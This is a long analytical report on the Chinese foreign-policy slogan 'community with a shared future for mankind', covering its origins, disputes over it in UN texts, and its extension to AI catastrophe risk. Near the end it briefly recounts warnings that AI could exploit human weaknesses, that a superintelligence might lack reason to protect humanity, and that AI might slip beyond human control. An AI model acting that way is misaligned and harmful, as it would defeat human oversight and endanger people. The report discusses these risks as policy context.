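# "Community with a shared future for mankind" as a Chinese argument for US–China cooperation on AI catastrophe

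## What the doctrine says and how it became official, 2007 to 2018

"Community with a shared future for mankind" is the central slogan of Chinese foreign policy under Xi Jinping, who has led the Chinese Communist Party since November 2012. Some Chinese officials, scholars and commentators use it to argue that Beijing and Washington have reason to work together to prevent a catastrophe caused by advanced AI, because such a catastrophe, whether through loss of human control, misuse or military accident, would threaten every country. Whether that argument can support talks between the two governments, or is useful mainly in worldwide forums, depends partly on what Chinese leaders meant by the slogan before they applied it to AI.

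### From Taiwan to all mankind

The Chinese phrase is 人类命运共同体, *renlei mingyun gongtongti*. *Renlei* means humanity and *mingyun* means fate or destiny. *Gongtongti*, literally "common body", means a community, as in the Chinese name of the former European Community. The word already includes the idea of sharing, so the most literal translation of *mingyun gongtongti* is "community of fate".

That shorter phrase predates its use in Chinese diplomacy. Bandurski (2019), in *The Future of Common Destiny*, reports that the media scholar Qian Gang traced it to a 1953 Chinese translation of Stalin, in a passage where Stalin attacks the Austrian socialist Otto Bauer for defining a nation as a community of fate. Bandurski also sees a model in the 1951 treaty that founded the European Coal and Steel Community, in which six governments wrote of their "common destiny."

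Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, used the phrase about Taiwan in his report to the Party Congress of October 2007. He said the 1.3 billion people of the mainland and the 23 million of Taiwan were a *mingyun gongtongti* joined by blood. China Daily's bilingual text, *十七大报告全文英汉对照* (2007), translates the phrase as "share a common destiny", so readers of the English alone would not know it was there.

Four years later, in a White Paper of September 2011, officials applied the phrase to the whole world, writing that economic interdependence had made it "a community of common destiny" (summarised in China Daily's *China's peaceful development chosen by history*, 2011). Dai Bingguo, then the senior official for foreign affairs, made the same point in an article that China Daily (2011) carried that month, and immediately went on to describe global challenges as major threats to human survival. So before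 Xi took office, the phrase could already be read in the way that matters most for AI, as a common fate created by a common danger.

Hu added "mankind" to the phrase on 8 November 2012, in his report to the next Party Congress. Stella Chen's *Community of Common Destiny for Mankind*, an entry in a dictionary of Party language, dates the phrase's official debut to that day. That is right for the full phrase, but its core had already appeared in the 2007 Congress report. Hu said little about danger in the passage. He asked each country to make room for others' legitimate concerns while pursuing its own interests.

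Xi adopted the phrase almost immediately. In Moscow in March 2013, on his first foreign trip as president, he told students that the world had become a global village and its people increasingly a "community of common destiny", each carrying something of the others, according to Stella Chen. That October, he told a conference on diplomacy with China's neighbours that awareness of such a community should take root in their countries. The state broadcaster CGTN cites Chen Xieyuan's count in *Chinese Terminology* of 62 uses of "community of common destiny" by Xi in the three years after the 2012 Congress, in reference to China's relations with other countries and especially its neighbours. The same article says Xi formally presented the idea to the world at UN headquarters in September 2015, while other state media date this to the Moscow speech.

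### Why "destiny" became "future"

The official English changed in that 2015 speech. Translators who had written "common destiny" in 2013 now wrote "community of shared future for mankind". Stella Chen plausibly infers that officials realized "destiny" suggested something inevitable to foreign audiences and made it easier for critics to read expansionism into the talk of prospering together.

The switch took time to spread. When Xi spoke in Geneva in January 2017, the president of the UN General Assembly still praised his "community of common destiny of mankind", according to the text in the United Nations' *High Level Meeting on ‘Building the Community of Common Destiny of Mankind’*. The English wording has never quite settled. Xi's translators used "community *of* shared future" in Geneva, and the Party's translators chose "community *with a* shared future" nine months later. The official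 English of the 2018 state constitution, in China Daily's *Amendment to the Constitution of the People’s Republic of China* (2018), has "humanity" where other versions have "mankind". The Chinese phrase is the same in each case and has always contained the word "fate". The older translation suits an argument about catastrophe better, because a shared fate can be a bad one.

### What Xi put into it

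The best source for the doctrine's content is Xi (2017), *Work Together to Build a Community of Shared Future for Mankind*, a speech he gave at the UN Office in Geneva on 18 January. He called for five kinds of world. The first is a world of lasting peace, which countries reach through dialogue and through partnerships instead of alliances. The second is a world of common security. Xi argued that no country can be safe while others are in turmoil, and he discussed terrorism, refugees and epidemics. The third is a world of common prosperity, which comes from open trade and coordinated economic policy. The fourth is an open and inclusive world, in which no civilisation ranks above another. The fifth is a clean and beautiful world, with low-carbon growth and the Paris climate agreement intact.

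Xi put sovereign equality ahead of all five, calling it "the most important norm governing state-to-state relations". He said it requires respect for every country's dignity, no interference in its internal affairs, and the right of each country to choose its own social system and path of development. Bandurski reads this principle as the core of the doctrine. European governments that spoke of a common destiny meant to bind their nations into something above the nation-state, whereas the states in Xi's community keep their full sovereignty and stay out of each other's politics.

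Part of the Geneva speech concerns shared danger. Xi said that mankind has only one Earth and called terrorism the common enemy of mankind. He compared nuclear weapons to the sword of Damocles and said they should be prohibited and eventually destroyed. He also wanted the deep sea, the polar regions, outer space and the internet to become areas of cooperation rather than "a wrestling ground for competition". AI would fit most naturally in these passages.

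Most of the doctrine, though, is about how states should deal with one another, which makes it a plan for world order. *Xi's Vision for Transforming Global Governance* (Tobin 2018), an early and much-cited American analysis, concluded that if Beijing succeeded, a network of partnerships centred on China would replace the US system of treaty alliances, and China's one-party model would be widely accepted as a superior alternative to electoral democracy. The Center for Strategic Translation's glossary entry, *Community of Common Destiny for All Mankind*, is harsher, concluding that the new order would give China the central role in world governance and have no place for "universal values" or human rights as liberals understand them. The entry also traces the doctrine's five fields (politics, security, the economy, culture and the environment) to Hu's earlier slogan of a "harmonious world".

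The preference for "non-alliance" and the call to "reject dominance by just one or several countries" are in Xi's own words. A China-centred order is an inference, and Xi denied it in Geneva, promising that China would never seek hegemony or a sphere of influence. But the inference has support. In June 2018, as Tobin notes, Xi told China's diplomats to take an active part in *leading* the reform of global governance, and he tied the instruction to the doctrine. He and earlier leaders had previously spoken only of participating in that reform. Even on the mildest reading, a foreign government that endorses the slogan endorses much more than the claim that some dangers are common to all, which is one reason several governments later objected to it in UN texts.

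### Into two constitutions

In October 2017 Xi devoted a section of his report to the 19th Party Congress to the doctrine and put the slogan in the section's title (China Daily, *党的十九大报告(双语全文)*). On 24 October the Congress wrote it into the Party's constitution. In the official English text (Communist Party of China, 2017), the Party undertakes to "work to build a community with a shared future for mankind". In the same sentence, it undertakes to safeguard China's sovereignty and oppose "hegemonism and power politics", Beijing's usual terms for American dominance. The next sentence contains the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence, which Premier Zhou Enlai proposed in 1954 and which include non-interference.

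The state constitution followed on 11 March 2018, when the National People's Congress, China's legislature, adopted a package of amendments by 2,958 votes to two, with three abstentions. Article 35 of the package, in NPC Observer's *Annotated Translation* (2018), adds the slogan to the preamble's paragraph on foreign policy, between the Five Principles and a pledge to oppose imperialism, hegemonism and colonialism. Chinese scholars disagree about whether the preamble has legal force, so the addition matters mainly for political reasons, but it matters a good deal. In August 2018 Yang Jiechi, then China's top diplomat, called building the community "the overall goal of China's foreign affairs work in the new era".

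### How a set phrase works

Party members call a formulation of this kind a *tifa*. Wang (2025), in the RAND study *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, explains that leaders argue over the wording in internal channels and publish it through the propaganda system once they agree, or appear to. Officials then repeat it word for word to show loyalty, a practice called *biaotai*. They may not paraphrase, because the leadership treats the wording as an exact political judgement that other words would alter. Qian Gang, writing for ChinaFile, likewise stresses that the Party always uses such phrases deliberately. Wang adds that a *tifa*'s importance depends on its place in Party documents rather than on how often a speaker repeats it. By that measure, the phrase's place in the two constitutions matters more than CGTN's count of 62.

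The doctrine's meaning is much less rigid than its wording. The Center for Strategic Translation's *How to Recognize and Understand Great Changes of a Century* shows how this happens with another of Xi's phrases, "great changes unseen in a century". A leader introduces a phrase with a clear broad sense but vague details, and officials, propagandists and scholars then compete to attach their own ideas and priorities to it. In 2019 two state think tanks asked six scholars what the "great changes" were. All six saw the end of an era of Western dominance, but Jin Canrong wrote about opportunity for China, while Zhu Feng focused on risk and uncertainty.

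This gives an author political protection. A professor who thinks China should talk to the United States about dangerous AI can present the idea as a way to carry out Xi's doctrine, and a colleague who criticizes it must then avoid seeming to criticize Xi. The drawback is that the proposal reaches readers abroad tied to everything else in the doctrine.

Repeating the slogan is therefore weak evidence of belief. An official who recites it shows that the leadership has approved it and that the official knows this. The Center for Strategic Translation distinguishes scholars who agree with the official consensus from those who "believe they must appeal to" it, and a reader cannot tell from the slogan alone which kind is writing. Repetition does not prove central direction either. Zeng argues in *Slogan Politics* that analysts vastly exaggerate Beijing's ability to make domestic actors use its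 foreign policy concepts uniformly. Better evidence of conviction is whatever an author adds that the slogan did not require, such as a particular danger, a concrete proposal, or a concession that China itself would have to make.

For the same reason, it matters whether a text contains the slogan. Many people in China and elsewhere write that advanced AI poses "risks shared by all humanity". This is a claim about danger, and an American or a European can accept it without accepting anything about alliances, sovereignty or the future of world order. A Chinese author who writes this way may have the doctrine in mind, may be avoiding it, or may simply be describing the risk. A text contains the slogan only if 人类命运共同体 appears in the Chinese. English is an unreliable guide because translators left the phrase out of the English version of Hu's 2007 report, and "shared future" may be just an ordinary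 expression in English.

### Communities of two

The doctrine also has a bilateral form, in which Beijing declares a community with one other country. Xi has often proposed such communities on visits to developing countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America. When he visited Vietnam in December 2023, the two governments pledged in a joint statement to build a China–Vietnam community with a shared future. In this form the phrase signals close relations, and a partner's agreement to it is a diplomatic gain for Beijing.

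Xi seldom offered a community of shared future to rich countries. Speaking to the British Parliament in October 2015, he used the cooler phrase "community of common interests", which omits the idea of a shared fate. In the Geneva speech that set out the doctrine, he said that China would strive for "a new model of major country relations with the United States", which he defined by mutual respect, "win-win cooperation" and the absence of conflict and confrontation. In the same sentence he described China's relationship with Russia as a "comprehensive strategic partnership of coordination". According to Tobin, China and the United States set up a "constructive strategic partnership" in the late 1990s, but successive American administrations dropped the term, and by 2018 the two countries had no named partnership. The United States belonged to Xi's community only as part of mankind, so a Chinese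 author who wanted to use the doctrine to argue for talks between these two governments would have to explain why it applied to them in particular.

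## Earlier shared threats and the dispute over the phrase at the UN, 2015 to 2021

Before Chinese officials applied the doctrine to AI, Xi had applied it to four other cross-border threats: cyberattacks, nuclear terrorism, climate change and COVID-19. The United States worked with China on some of them. If the doctrine helped bring about this cooperation, the cooperation should have come after it, and the two governments' joint texts should show some trace of the doctrine.

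### Cyberspace

On 16 December 2015, Xi opened the Chinese government's second World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. China Daily (2015) reported his call to "jointly build a community of shared future in cyberspace" under a "multilateral, democratic and transparent" system of governance. A second report in China Daily (2015) lists the threats he named as cyber surveillance, cyber attacks and cyber terrorism. Surveillance came first, two years after Edward Snowden's leaks had exposed the reach of American spying, so the United States was already among the countries suspected of it.

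In internet governance, "multilateral" means that governments decide, whereas Washington preferred a system in which companies, engineers and civic groups share the decisions. Cendrowski (2015) wrote in Fortune that executives from Alphabet and Apple were said to be at the conference, and that journalists at the venue could open sites that China blocks, such as Facebook. In a concept paper carried by China Daily (2019), the conference's organisers called the cyberspace community "an embodiment and major practice" of the wider doctrine.

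In September 2015, before the Wuzhen speech, Xi and President Barack Obama reached the one notable US–China agreement on cyberspace, that neither government would knowingly support the cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial gain. Obama's officials had been preparing sanctions against Chinese companies, which explains the timing better than the idea of a common future does.

The two governments later disagreed over rules for cyberspace. In 2018 the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted on two rival texts, a Russian one that China supported and an American one. *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2018* (2018), a tally by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, gives 109 votes to 45 for the Russian text and 139 to 11 for the American. Many countries voted for both. According to a United Nations press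 release, the Philippines was one of them, and its delegate urged the two sponsors to work together.

### Nuclear terrorism and climate change

Xi used the phrase in Washington on 1 April 2016, at the last of the Nuclear Security Summits, which Obama had begun in 2010 to keep bomb material away from terrorists. He called nuclear terrorism an enemy of all humanity and argued that no country could deal with it alone or stand aside. He asked states to build a community of common destiny for nuclear security while respecting one another's sovereignty, and wanted the International Atomic Energy Agency at the centre of the work.

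The two governments did cooperate on nuclear security. A training centre they had built together opened in Beijing two weeks before the summit. Chinese and American specialists were also converting small Chinese-designed research reactors to run without highly enriched uranium, finishing one in Ghana in 2017 and one in Nigeria in 2018, when relations were already souring. But Beijing and Washington had agreed on the centre in January 2011, when Hu Jintao was president. Nuclear terrorism was also an easy threat to cooperate against, because neither government suspected the other of it and neither had to give up a weapon to prevent it.

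Climate cooperation went much further. In Beijing on 12 November 2014, Obama and Xi jointly announced national targets. The United States would cut its emissions to 26–28 per cent below their 2005 level by 2025, and China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030. The two presidents issued further joint statements in September 2015 and March 2016, and both countries formally joined the Paris climate agreement on the same day in September 2016.

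In their 2014 announcement, Xi and Obama described climate change as one of the greatest threats facing humanity. They used the language of shared risk but not the slogan, which Xi reserved for a worldwide audience. At the opening of the Paris conference in November 2015, he said that the effort against climate change held lessons for building a community of common destiny for mankind. He was now using climate cooperation as evidence for the doctrine.

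Each side's interests and a deal between the leaders explain the bargain well enough. Smog had become a political problem in Chinese cities, and the government already wanted to burn less coal and sell more clean technology. Obama wanted a global agreement before he left office and had written privately to Xi to propose that they act together. Acting together let each leader tell sceptics at home that the other large emitter was acting too.

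In June 2017 President Donald Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris agreement. Four months later the Party wrote the doctrine into its constitution. Joint climate diplomacy largely stopped, even though the danger had not changed and the slogan was more prominent than ever. It resumed because a new American president wanted it to, and in April 2021 the envoys John Kerry and Xie Zhenhua issued a joint statement.

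### COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic threatened every country. In March 2020, Xi proposed a community of health for mankind in a message to the French president. On 18 May he presented the idea to the World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization (WHO), as a "global community of health for all". He asked governments to let the WHO lead, pledged $2 billion over two years, and promised that any Chinese vaccine would be a global public good.

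Eleven days later Trump announced that the United States would end its relationship with the WHO, which he said Beijing controlled. The Security Council did not adopt a resolution calling for ceasefires during the pandemic until July, because the United States and China disagreed over whether it should mention the WHO.

The shared threat of COVID-19 did not bring the United States and China together, mainly because they argued over who was to blame for it. American officials wanted to know where the virus had come from and what Chinese officials had hidden. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman suggested that American soldiers might have brought it to Wuhan.

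Four cases are too few to settle the question, especially since Obama's departure accounts for much of the difference between the earlier and later ones. The political cover the doctrine gives may also have helped Chinese officials propose working with Americans, which would not show in a joint statement. But there is no sign that the slogan influenced anyone in Washington.

### The phrase enters UN texts

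Chinese diplomats meanwhile worked to put the phrase into UN documents, and at first they met little resistance. In February 2017 the UN Commission for Social Development included it in a resolution on Africa's development. In March all fifteen members of the Security Council, including the United States, voted for resolution 2344 on Afghanistan, which also contained the phrase.

That October the phrase appeared in a draft resolution against placing weapons in outer space, which Russia, China and 24 other states sponsored. The United Nations' *No first placement of weapons in outer space* (2017) calls for agreements to prevent an arms race "in a common effort towards a community of shared future for humankind". The First Committee approved the draft by 122 votes to 4 with 48 abstentions, and the full Assembly by 131 to 4 with 48, according to a United Nations table. Reaching Critical Will's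 *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2017* (2017) records that a companion text passed in committee by 121 to 5 with 45 abstentions.

Those totals are poor evidence of support for or opposition to the phrase. The first resolution promoted a space weapons treaty that China and Russia had drafted and that Washington rejected as impossible to verify, so governments had other reasons to vote as they did.

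### "To glorify their head of state"

The dispute became public on 23 March 2018 in the Human Rights Council in Geneva. China had submitted a resolution on "mutually beneficial cooperation" in human rights that included a call to build a community of shared future. Its delegate argued that all peoples lived on the same Earth and faced common challenges. Chinese advocates now apply the same reasoning to AI, but in 2018 it supported a text about how governments should deal with one another on human rights.

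UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Adopts 10 Texts* (2018) records 28 votes for the resolution, 17 abstentions and one vote against, from the United States. The American delegate said that China was trying to weaken the UN's human rights system and that the resolution's "feel good" language would benefit autocratic states at the expense of people's rights. Reuters quoted a US diplomat as saying that Chinese officials had been open about wanting "to glorify their head of state".

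The countries that abstained also objected to the text. Slovakia, speaking for the European Union, said some of its concepts were at odds with the UN Charter. In the Australian Mission to the United Nations' *Resolution on Promoting Mutually Beneficial Cooperation in the Field of Human Rights* (2018), Australia's diplomats objected that nobody had clearly explained the phrase, and that the text focused on relations between states instead of the rights of individuals. Mexico's delegate also called the phrase unclear but voted for the resolution. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's spokeswoman, Hua Chunying, mocked the American vote as "isolated" in CGTN's *China slams American 'arrogance' after US rejects human rights resolution* (2018). The United States did cast the only vote against the resolution, but it was not alone in having objections.

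The United States left the Council that June, and opposition grew. A successor resolution in June 2020 passed by 23 votes to 16, with eight abstentions, according to The Wire, an Indian news site. Some of the voters had changed because the Council's membership rotates, but Togo, which had voted yes in 2018, now voted no. In *Explanation of Vote on Promoting Mutually Beneficial Cooperation*, Japan's ambassador, Okaniwa (2020), said the terms were still unclear. The Australian Mission to the United Nations also complained, in its *Explanation of Vote* (2020), that the Chinese drafters had not clarified them. India abstained, and its delegate said that such phrases had "not found universal acceptance".

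### A vote on the words alone

Two votes in the First Committee on 5 November 2019 are the best measure of feeling about the phrase. Delegations had asked for separate votes on the paragraphs that contained it in two resolutions on outer space. The committee kept one paragraph by 111 votes to 40, with 12 abstentions, according to the verbatim record (United Nations, 2019). It kept the other, in the resolution against placing weapons in space, by 114 to 42, with 10 abstentions (United Nations, *First Committee Approves 11 Drafts Covering Control over Conventional Arms*, 2019).

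The committee then approved that second resolution as a whole by 123 to 14, with 40 abstentions. Three times as many governments opposed the paragraph as opposed the whole resolution. On the other resolution, India voted against the paragraph but for the resolution as a whole.

France's delegate, speaking also for Britain and the United States, said that the phrase "was inserted by China to promote its own vision of multilateralism". He added that no government should support wording in multilateral documents that served one country's interests. The American delegate said the phrase had no agreed definition in the UN system, and he would have accepted familiar wording from the 1967 Outer Space Treaty instead.

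China's delegate, Zuo Rui, answered that the phrase described outer space accurately and came from earlier resolutions, and that the calls for separate votes were meant to divide the committee. The delegate of Pakistan, a friend of China, defended the phrase as a noble goal in all international relations, "in particular for seeking a just and stable world order". This defence partly confirmed what the critics were saying.

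### Six words in an anniversary declaration

In 2020 the dispute spread from the slogan to a different phrase, "shared vision for a common future", which appeared in the 17 June final draft of a declaration for the UN's 75th anniversary. The coordinators had circulated the draft under a silence procedure, in which a text passes unless a government objects by a deadline. Indian officials told The Wire that the phrase had been missing from every draft open to negotiation.

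On 23 June Britain objected on behalf of itself, Australia, Canada, India, New Zealand and the United States. The six wanted "a better future as envisaged in the preamble of the UN Charter". China, Russia, Pakistan and Syria protested, and China pointed out that the disputed wording had been in the resolution of June 2019 that set up the anniversary. The Assembly's president settled the dispute with "the common future of present and coming generations", which the six accepted because it echoed the Charter. The Hindu's *UN declaration delayed over climate text* describes a further delay over a climate passage. The president announced consensus on 7 July, according to IISD (2020).

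UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the UN, was scathing about the objection in its *Statement in response to the UK's position on a resolution*. It traced the wording back through decades of UN documents to the 1987 Brundtland report on sustainable development, and noted that Theresa May had used it as Britain's prime minister. It also pointed out that the Charter's opening words, "We the peoples", came from the American constitution. The charity had a strong case on the history of the wording, but the six governments were reacting to who favoured it in 2020 and how late it had turned up.

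### What critics think the phrase is for

Tobin, writing about Chinese strategy in general, read the doctrine as a plan for a China-centred order. Other critics read the UN campaign in a similar way. Vijay Gokhale, a former Indian foreign secretary, argued in an essay summarised by The Wire that the slogan set out a plan to take over the world order by slowly taking over its institutions. The legal scholar Larry Catá Backer argued in *On the Internationalization of China's "New Era" Theory* (2018) that supporters and opponents of the 2018 resolution had both missed its importance, which was that it exported Xi's official ideology into international texts.

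A more dismissive view is that the phrase is too vague to bind anyone, which fits the legal facts. General Assembly and Human Rights Council resolutions do not bind states as treaties do, and the space resolutions use the phrase only in their preambles. The Council's 2018 resolution did little more than commission a study and call on states to cooperate. *With Its Latest Human Rights Council Resolution, China Continues Its Assault* (China Change, 2018) calls the text "almost mind numbing" in its bromides but still sees a purpose behind them.

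The phrase can be vague and still serve a purpose, because UN drafters treat wording from one adopted text as acceptable in the next. China's delegates relied on this practice in 2019 and 2020. An undefined phrase can therefore spread widely before anyone has to agree on its meaning, and the government that coined it is best placed to supply that meaning later. This is a good enough reason for a government to refuse the phrase, but it does not amount to a takeover of the world order, and Gokhale's version goes further than the votes can support.

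*Envoy stresses China's concept of shared future for humanity* (Zhang, 2022) quotes the fullest Chinese reply, from Li Song, China's disarmament ambassador. Li called the wording neutral and free of ideological overtones. He said that governments opposed it "just because this is an initiative proposed by China", and that nobody had dissented in the first two years. The lists for 2017 and 2018 do show no separate votes on the space paragraphs, but the United States had already voted against the phrase in Geneva in 2018.

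Li had a fair point about motive, since some of the objections were plainly about who wrote the phrase. It is harder to accept that the wording is neutral, because the Party has put the phrase in its own constitution, next to its opposition to "hegemonism".

### What these cases predict for AI

The slogan wins votes in global forums. More than a hundred governments supported it in 2019, including Brazil, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and Singapore, and Chinese diplomats can expect similar majorities for a text on AI. But the United States, whose companies build many of the most capable AI systems, did not support the slogan. A UN resolution on AI catastrophe that contains it would probably pass despite an American objection, and India and much of Europe would also be uneasy.

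Any joint text between Beijing and Washington will probably follow the 2014 climate announcement by referring to a threat to humanity without mentioning the doctrine. Even that language carries some risk, since the UN anniversary dispute showed that ordinary words can become suspect if they resemble the slogan and are introduced late. Older wording from the UN Charter or an existing treaty is safer.

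The kind of danger will probably matter more than the wording. Cooperation looks easiest against terrorists using AI to make a weapon, who would be an outside enemy of both governments, as nuclear terrorists were. Military uses look more like cyberspace, where each government regards the other as a large part of the threat. Before an accident, loss of control resembles climate change, because both countries help to create the danger and neither can remove it alone. After an accident in one country's laboratory, it might look much more like COVID-19, with the other government demanding to know who was responsible. That is a reason to agree on something early, but agreement may be harder than it was on climate. Obama and Xi each announced targets that their own governments had chosen, whereas a limit on dangerous AI development would probably require each side to check what the other was doing.

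## How the doctrine was extended to AI and its extreme risks, 2017 to 2024

By 2019, Chinese officials and their advisers had begun to apply the slogan to AI. A small group of Chinese scientists was already worried about the safety of advanced AI (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). For several years, the two groups' writing rarely overlapped, apart from one paper on military AI. Officials wrote about sharing the benefits of AI and every country's right to develop it, while the scientists wrote about disaster. Ambassador Zhang Jun covered both themes in a UN speech in July 2023, but he did not use one as an argument for the other.

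### Policy papers from 2017 to 2022

China's cabinet, the State Council, issued its national AI plan in July 2017, six months after Xi's Geneva speech. The plan does not use the slogan. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), from a project on Chinese technology policy now based at Stanford, the plan calls AI "a new focus of international competition". It aims to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, in the service of "the great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation", and warns of harm to jobs, privacy and social stability. Only one sentence, near the end, addresses dangers common to all countries. It promises to study "robot alienation", apparently meaning robots that stop serving people, and to cope with global challenges jointly.

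The slogan appears two years later in the preamble to eight principles for governing AI, which a national committee of experts issued on 17 June 2019. The preamble lists purposes, beginning with the healthy development of AI and ending, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), with "a community of common destiny for humanity". The eighth principle includes a request for more research on "potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI". The committee did not connect this request to the slogan, and it could have dropped the slogan without changing any of the principles.

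The slogan took on a larger role in December 2021, when China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021). The ministry argued that governments should agree on rules for military AI to prevent "serious harms or even disasters" to mankind. It added that such rules would build trust, help to prevent an arms race and contribute to a community with a shared future for mankind "in the AI field". The ministry was already arguing that a danger to everyone calls for cooperation and that cooperation builds the community, but it applied this reasoning only to military AI.

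The papers called for humans to control weapon systems and be able to suspend them at any time. They also asked "major countries" in particular not to seek absolute military advantage, which reads like a request to the United States. At the end they called on governments to remove "man-made barriers" in science and technology and to stop overstretching the notion of national security. An American official who accepted the argument about disaster would therefore have found a complaint about American trade restrictions a few paragraphs later.

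The ethics paper that followed in November 2022 covered civilian AI as well. Diplomats submitted it to a meeting of the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty restricting arms such as landmines. Wang Qingyun (2022), in *Paper calls for ethical governance of artificial intelligence*, reported that Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning used the slogan when she presented the paper the next day. In the *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022), the Chinese government uses the slogan to state its commitment "in the domain of AI". It asks governments to "bear in mind worst-case scenarios", without describing one, and to make developers keep AI under human control at all times. It also opposes "exclusive groups" and the "malicious obstruction" of other countries' technology. Six weeks earlier, the US Commerce Department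 had restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China.

### Three signatures and a warning

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind as signatories. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) reports more than 370 signatories, three of them from China: Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua University, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

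Zeng Yi was involved in both official AI governance and the warnings about extinction. He belonged to the national committee that wrote the 2019 principles, and in *China responsible on AI ethical governance* (November 2022) he used the slogan about AI while praising the ethics paper. A few days after signing the extinction statement, he argued in *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI* (2023) that countries should jointly guard global safety while sharing the benefits of AI. Global Times, a Party newspaper, published the article under a headline calling for urgent global regulation, so its editors evidently considered the subject safe to print.

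The extinction statement is purely about shared risk. An American organisation wrote it, and it contains nothing about sovereignty, alliances or the rights of developing countries. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the presence of prominent Chinese scientists among the signatories, and later at Bletchley Park, made AI safety respectable in China as a possible policy goal, though one that ranked below economic growth.

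### The "stop button" speech

The UN Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI on 18 July 2023, chaired by Britain. The two outside experts who spoke were Zeng Yi and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic.

Zeng's briefing, in the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023), describes two ways AI could cause human extinction. In the short term, AI systems can exploit human weaknesses, and nobody has found a way to protect people from that. In the long term, nobody has given a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, a practical reason to protect humankind, and Zeng thought that finding one might take decades. He asked the Council to consider a working group on AI, because experts would agree more easily than diplomats, and he wanted humans to make every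 final decision on nuclear weapons. He ended with "a shared future for all", which resembles the slogan but omits "community", so the briefing should not count as an appeal to the doctrine.

Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the UN, did use the slogan. In *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*, he warned that AI might turn into "a runaway wild horse". He asked governments to ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur" and that mankind can "press the stop button at critical moments". He was referring to loss of control in general, not only over weapons. He said that the day's discussion showed the "importance, necessity, and urgency" of building a community of shared future for mankind.

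He raised several other subjects between the stop button and the slogan. He asked for equal access to AI for developing countries, and he accused "a certain developed country" of building "exclusive small clubs" to preserve its technological hegemony. These points were also part of the discussion that supposedly showed the need for the community. He never argued that loss of control would harm every country, that no country could prevent it alone, and that even rivals must therefore limit what they build. His one demand about risky development was directed at leading companies, and he did not suggest what China and the United States might owe each other.

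Zhang Jun cited the 2017 development plan as evidence that China was already acting on the doctrine, but the doctrine does not appear in the plan. His claim makes more sense as an attempt to make Chinese policy look consistent in hindsight than as an explanation of why the plan was written.

Accounts of the speech included different parts of it. Global Times put the slogan in its headline, *AI development highlights necessity of building a community with a shared future* (2023), and also mentioned the stop button in the article. The UN's own summary, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, includes neither. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that campaigns against building superintelligence, quotes the horse and the button in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* but leaves out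 the slogan and the attack on Washington. This selection suits MIRI's aim of showing Americans that Beijing takes the danger seriously, and it also shows that the warning does not depend on the doctrine.

The American delegate, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, spoke after Zhang Jun. According to the UN summary, he talked about misinformation and malicious cyber operations and invited all states to endorse an American declaration on the responsible military use of AI. He did not respond to the point about loss of control.

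### A close reading of the 2023 Initiative

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at a Beijing forum for governments in the Belt and Road, his foreign infrastructure programme. The day before, the US Commerce Department had tightened its controls on AI chips. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), the ministry described the Initiative and three of Xi's other programmes, on development, security and civilisation, as part of China's effort to advance the doctrine. Zhang Jun asked the UN to circulate the Initiative to every member state in a *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*.

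China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), which has a short preamble and eleven recommendations, uses the phrase "community with a shared future for mankind" once, in its second paragraph. In that sentence, countries talk to one another and agree on fair rules, the rules help AI to benefit humanity, and this contributes to building the community. The community is therefore something that good governance helps to bring about. An argument from catastrophe would instead start with the community, since people who already share a fate have a reason to make rules.

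The fifth recommendation of the Global AI Governance Initiative, on testing AI systems according to their level of risk, calls on research and development bodies to make AI more explainable and predictable and to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The Initiative does not cover what a government should do if a developer cannot meet this duty, or whether one government might check on another. It does support discussions at the UN about an international institution to govern AI, which could in principle take up such questions.

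The Global AI Governance Initiative is much more specific about access. It calls for all states, whatever their size or social system, to have an equal right to develop and use AI. Xi used the phrase "social system" in Geneva to defend the right of one-party states to remain as they are. The initiative also calls for sharing AI knowledge and releasing AI technologies under open-source terms. It opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold other countries back, and the use of technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt the supply chain. Both objections were clearly aimed at the United States.

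The Initiative refers to "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges" and to terrorists and criminals who might misuse AI, and it says major countries need to be prudent with AI in the military field. It does not use the words "catastrophe", "extinction", "disaster" or "superintelligence". Its language is milder than that of the 2021 paper, which refers to "disasters", and much milder than Zhang Jun's image of a runaway horse three months earlier.

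The Chinese version comes slightly closer. In English, the governance of AI "bears on the future of humanity". In the Chinese text, reprinted for a UN commission in the Chinese government's *Contribution by China to the CSTD 2025-2026 priority theme* (2025), it bears on 全人类命运, the fate of all humanity. The slogan one paragraph later uses the same word for fate, *mingyun*, so a Chinese reader can see a link between what is at stake and the community that is to be built. Translating the word as "future" hides this link. Even so, the Chinese text does not explain what might go wrong.

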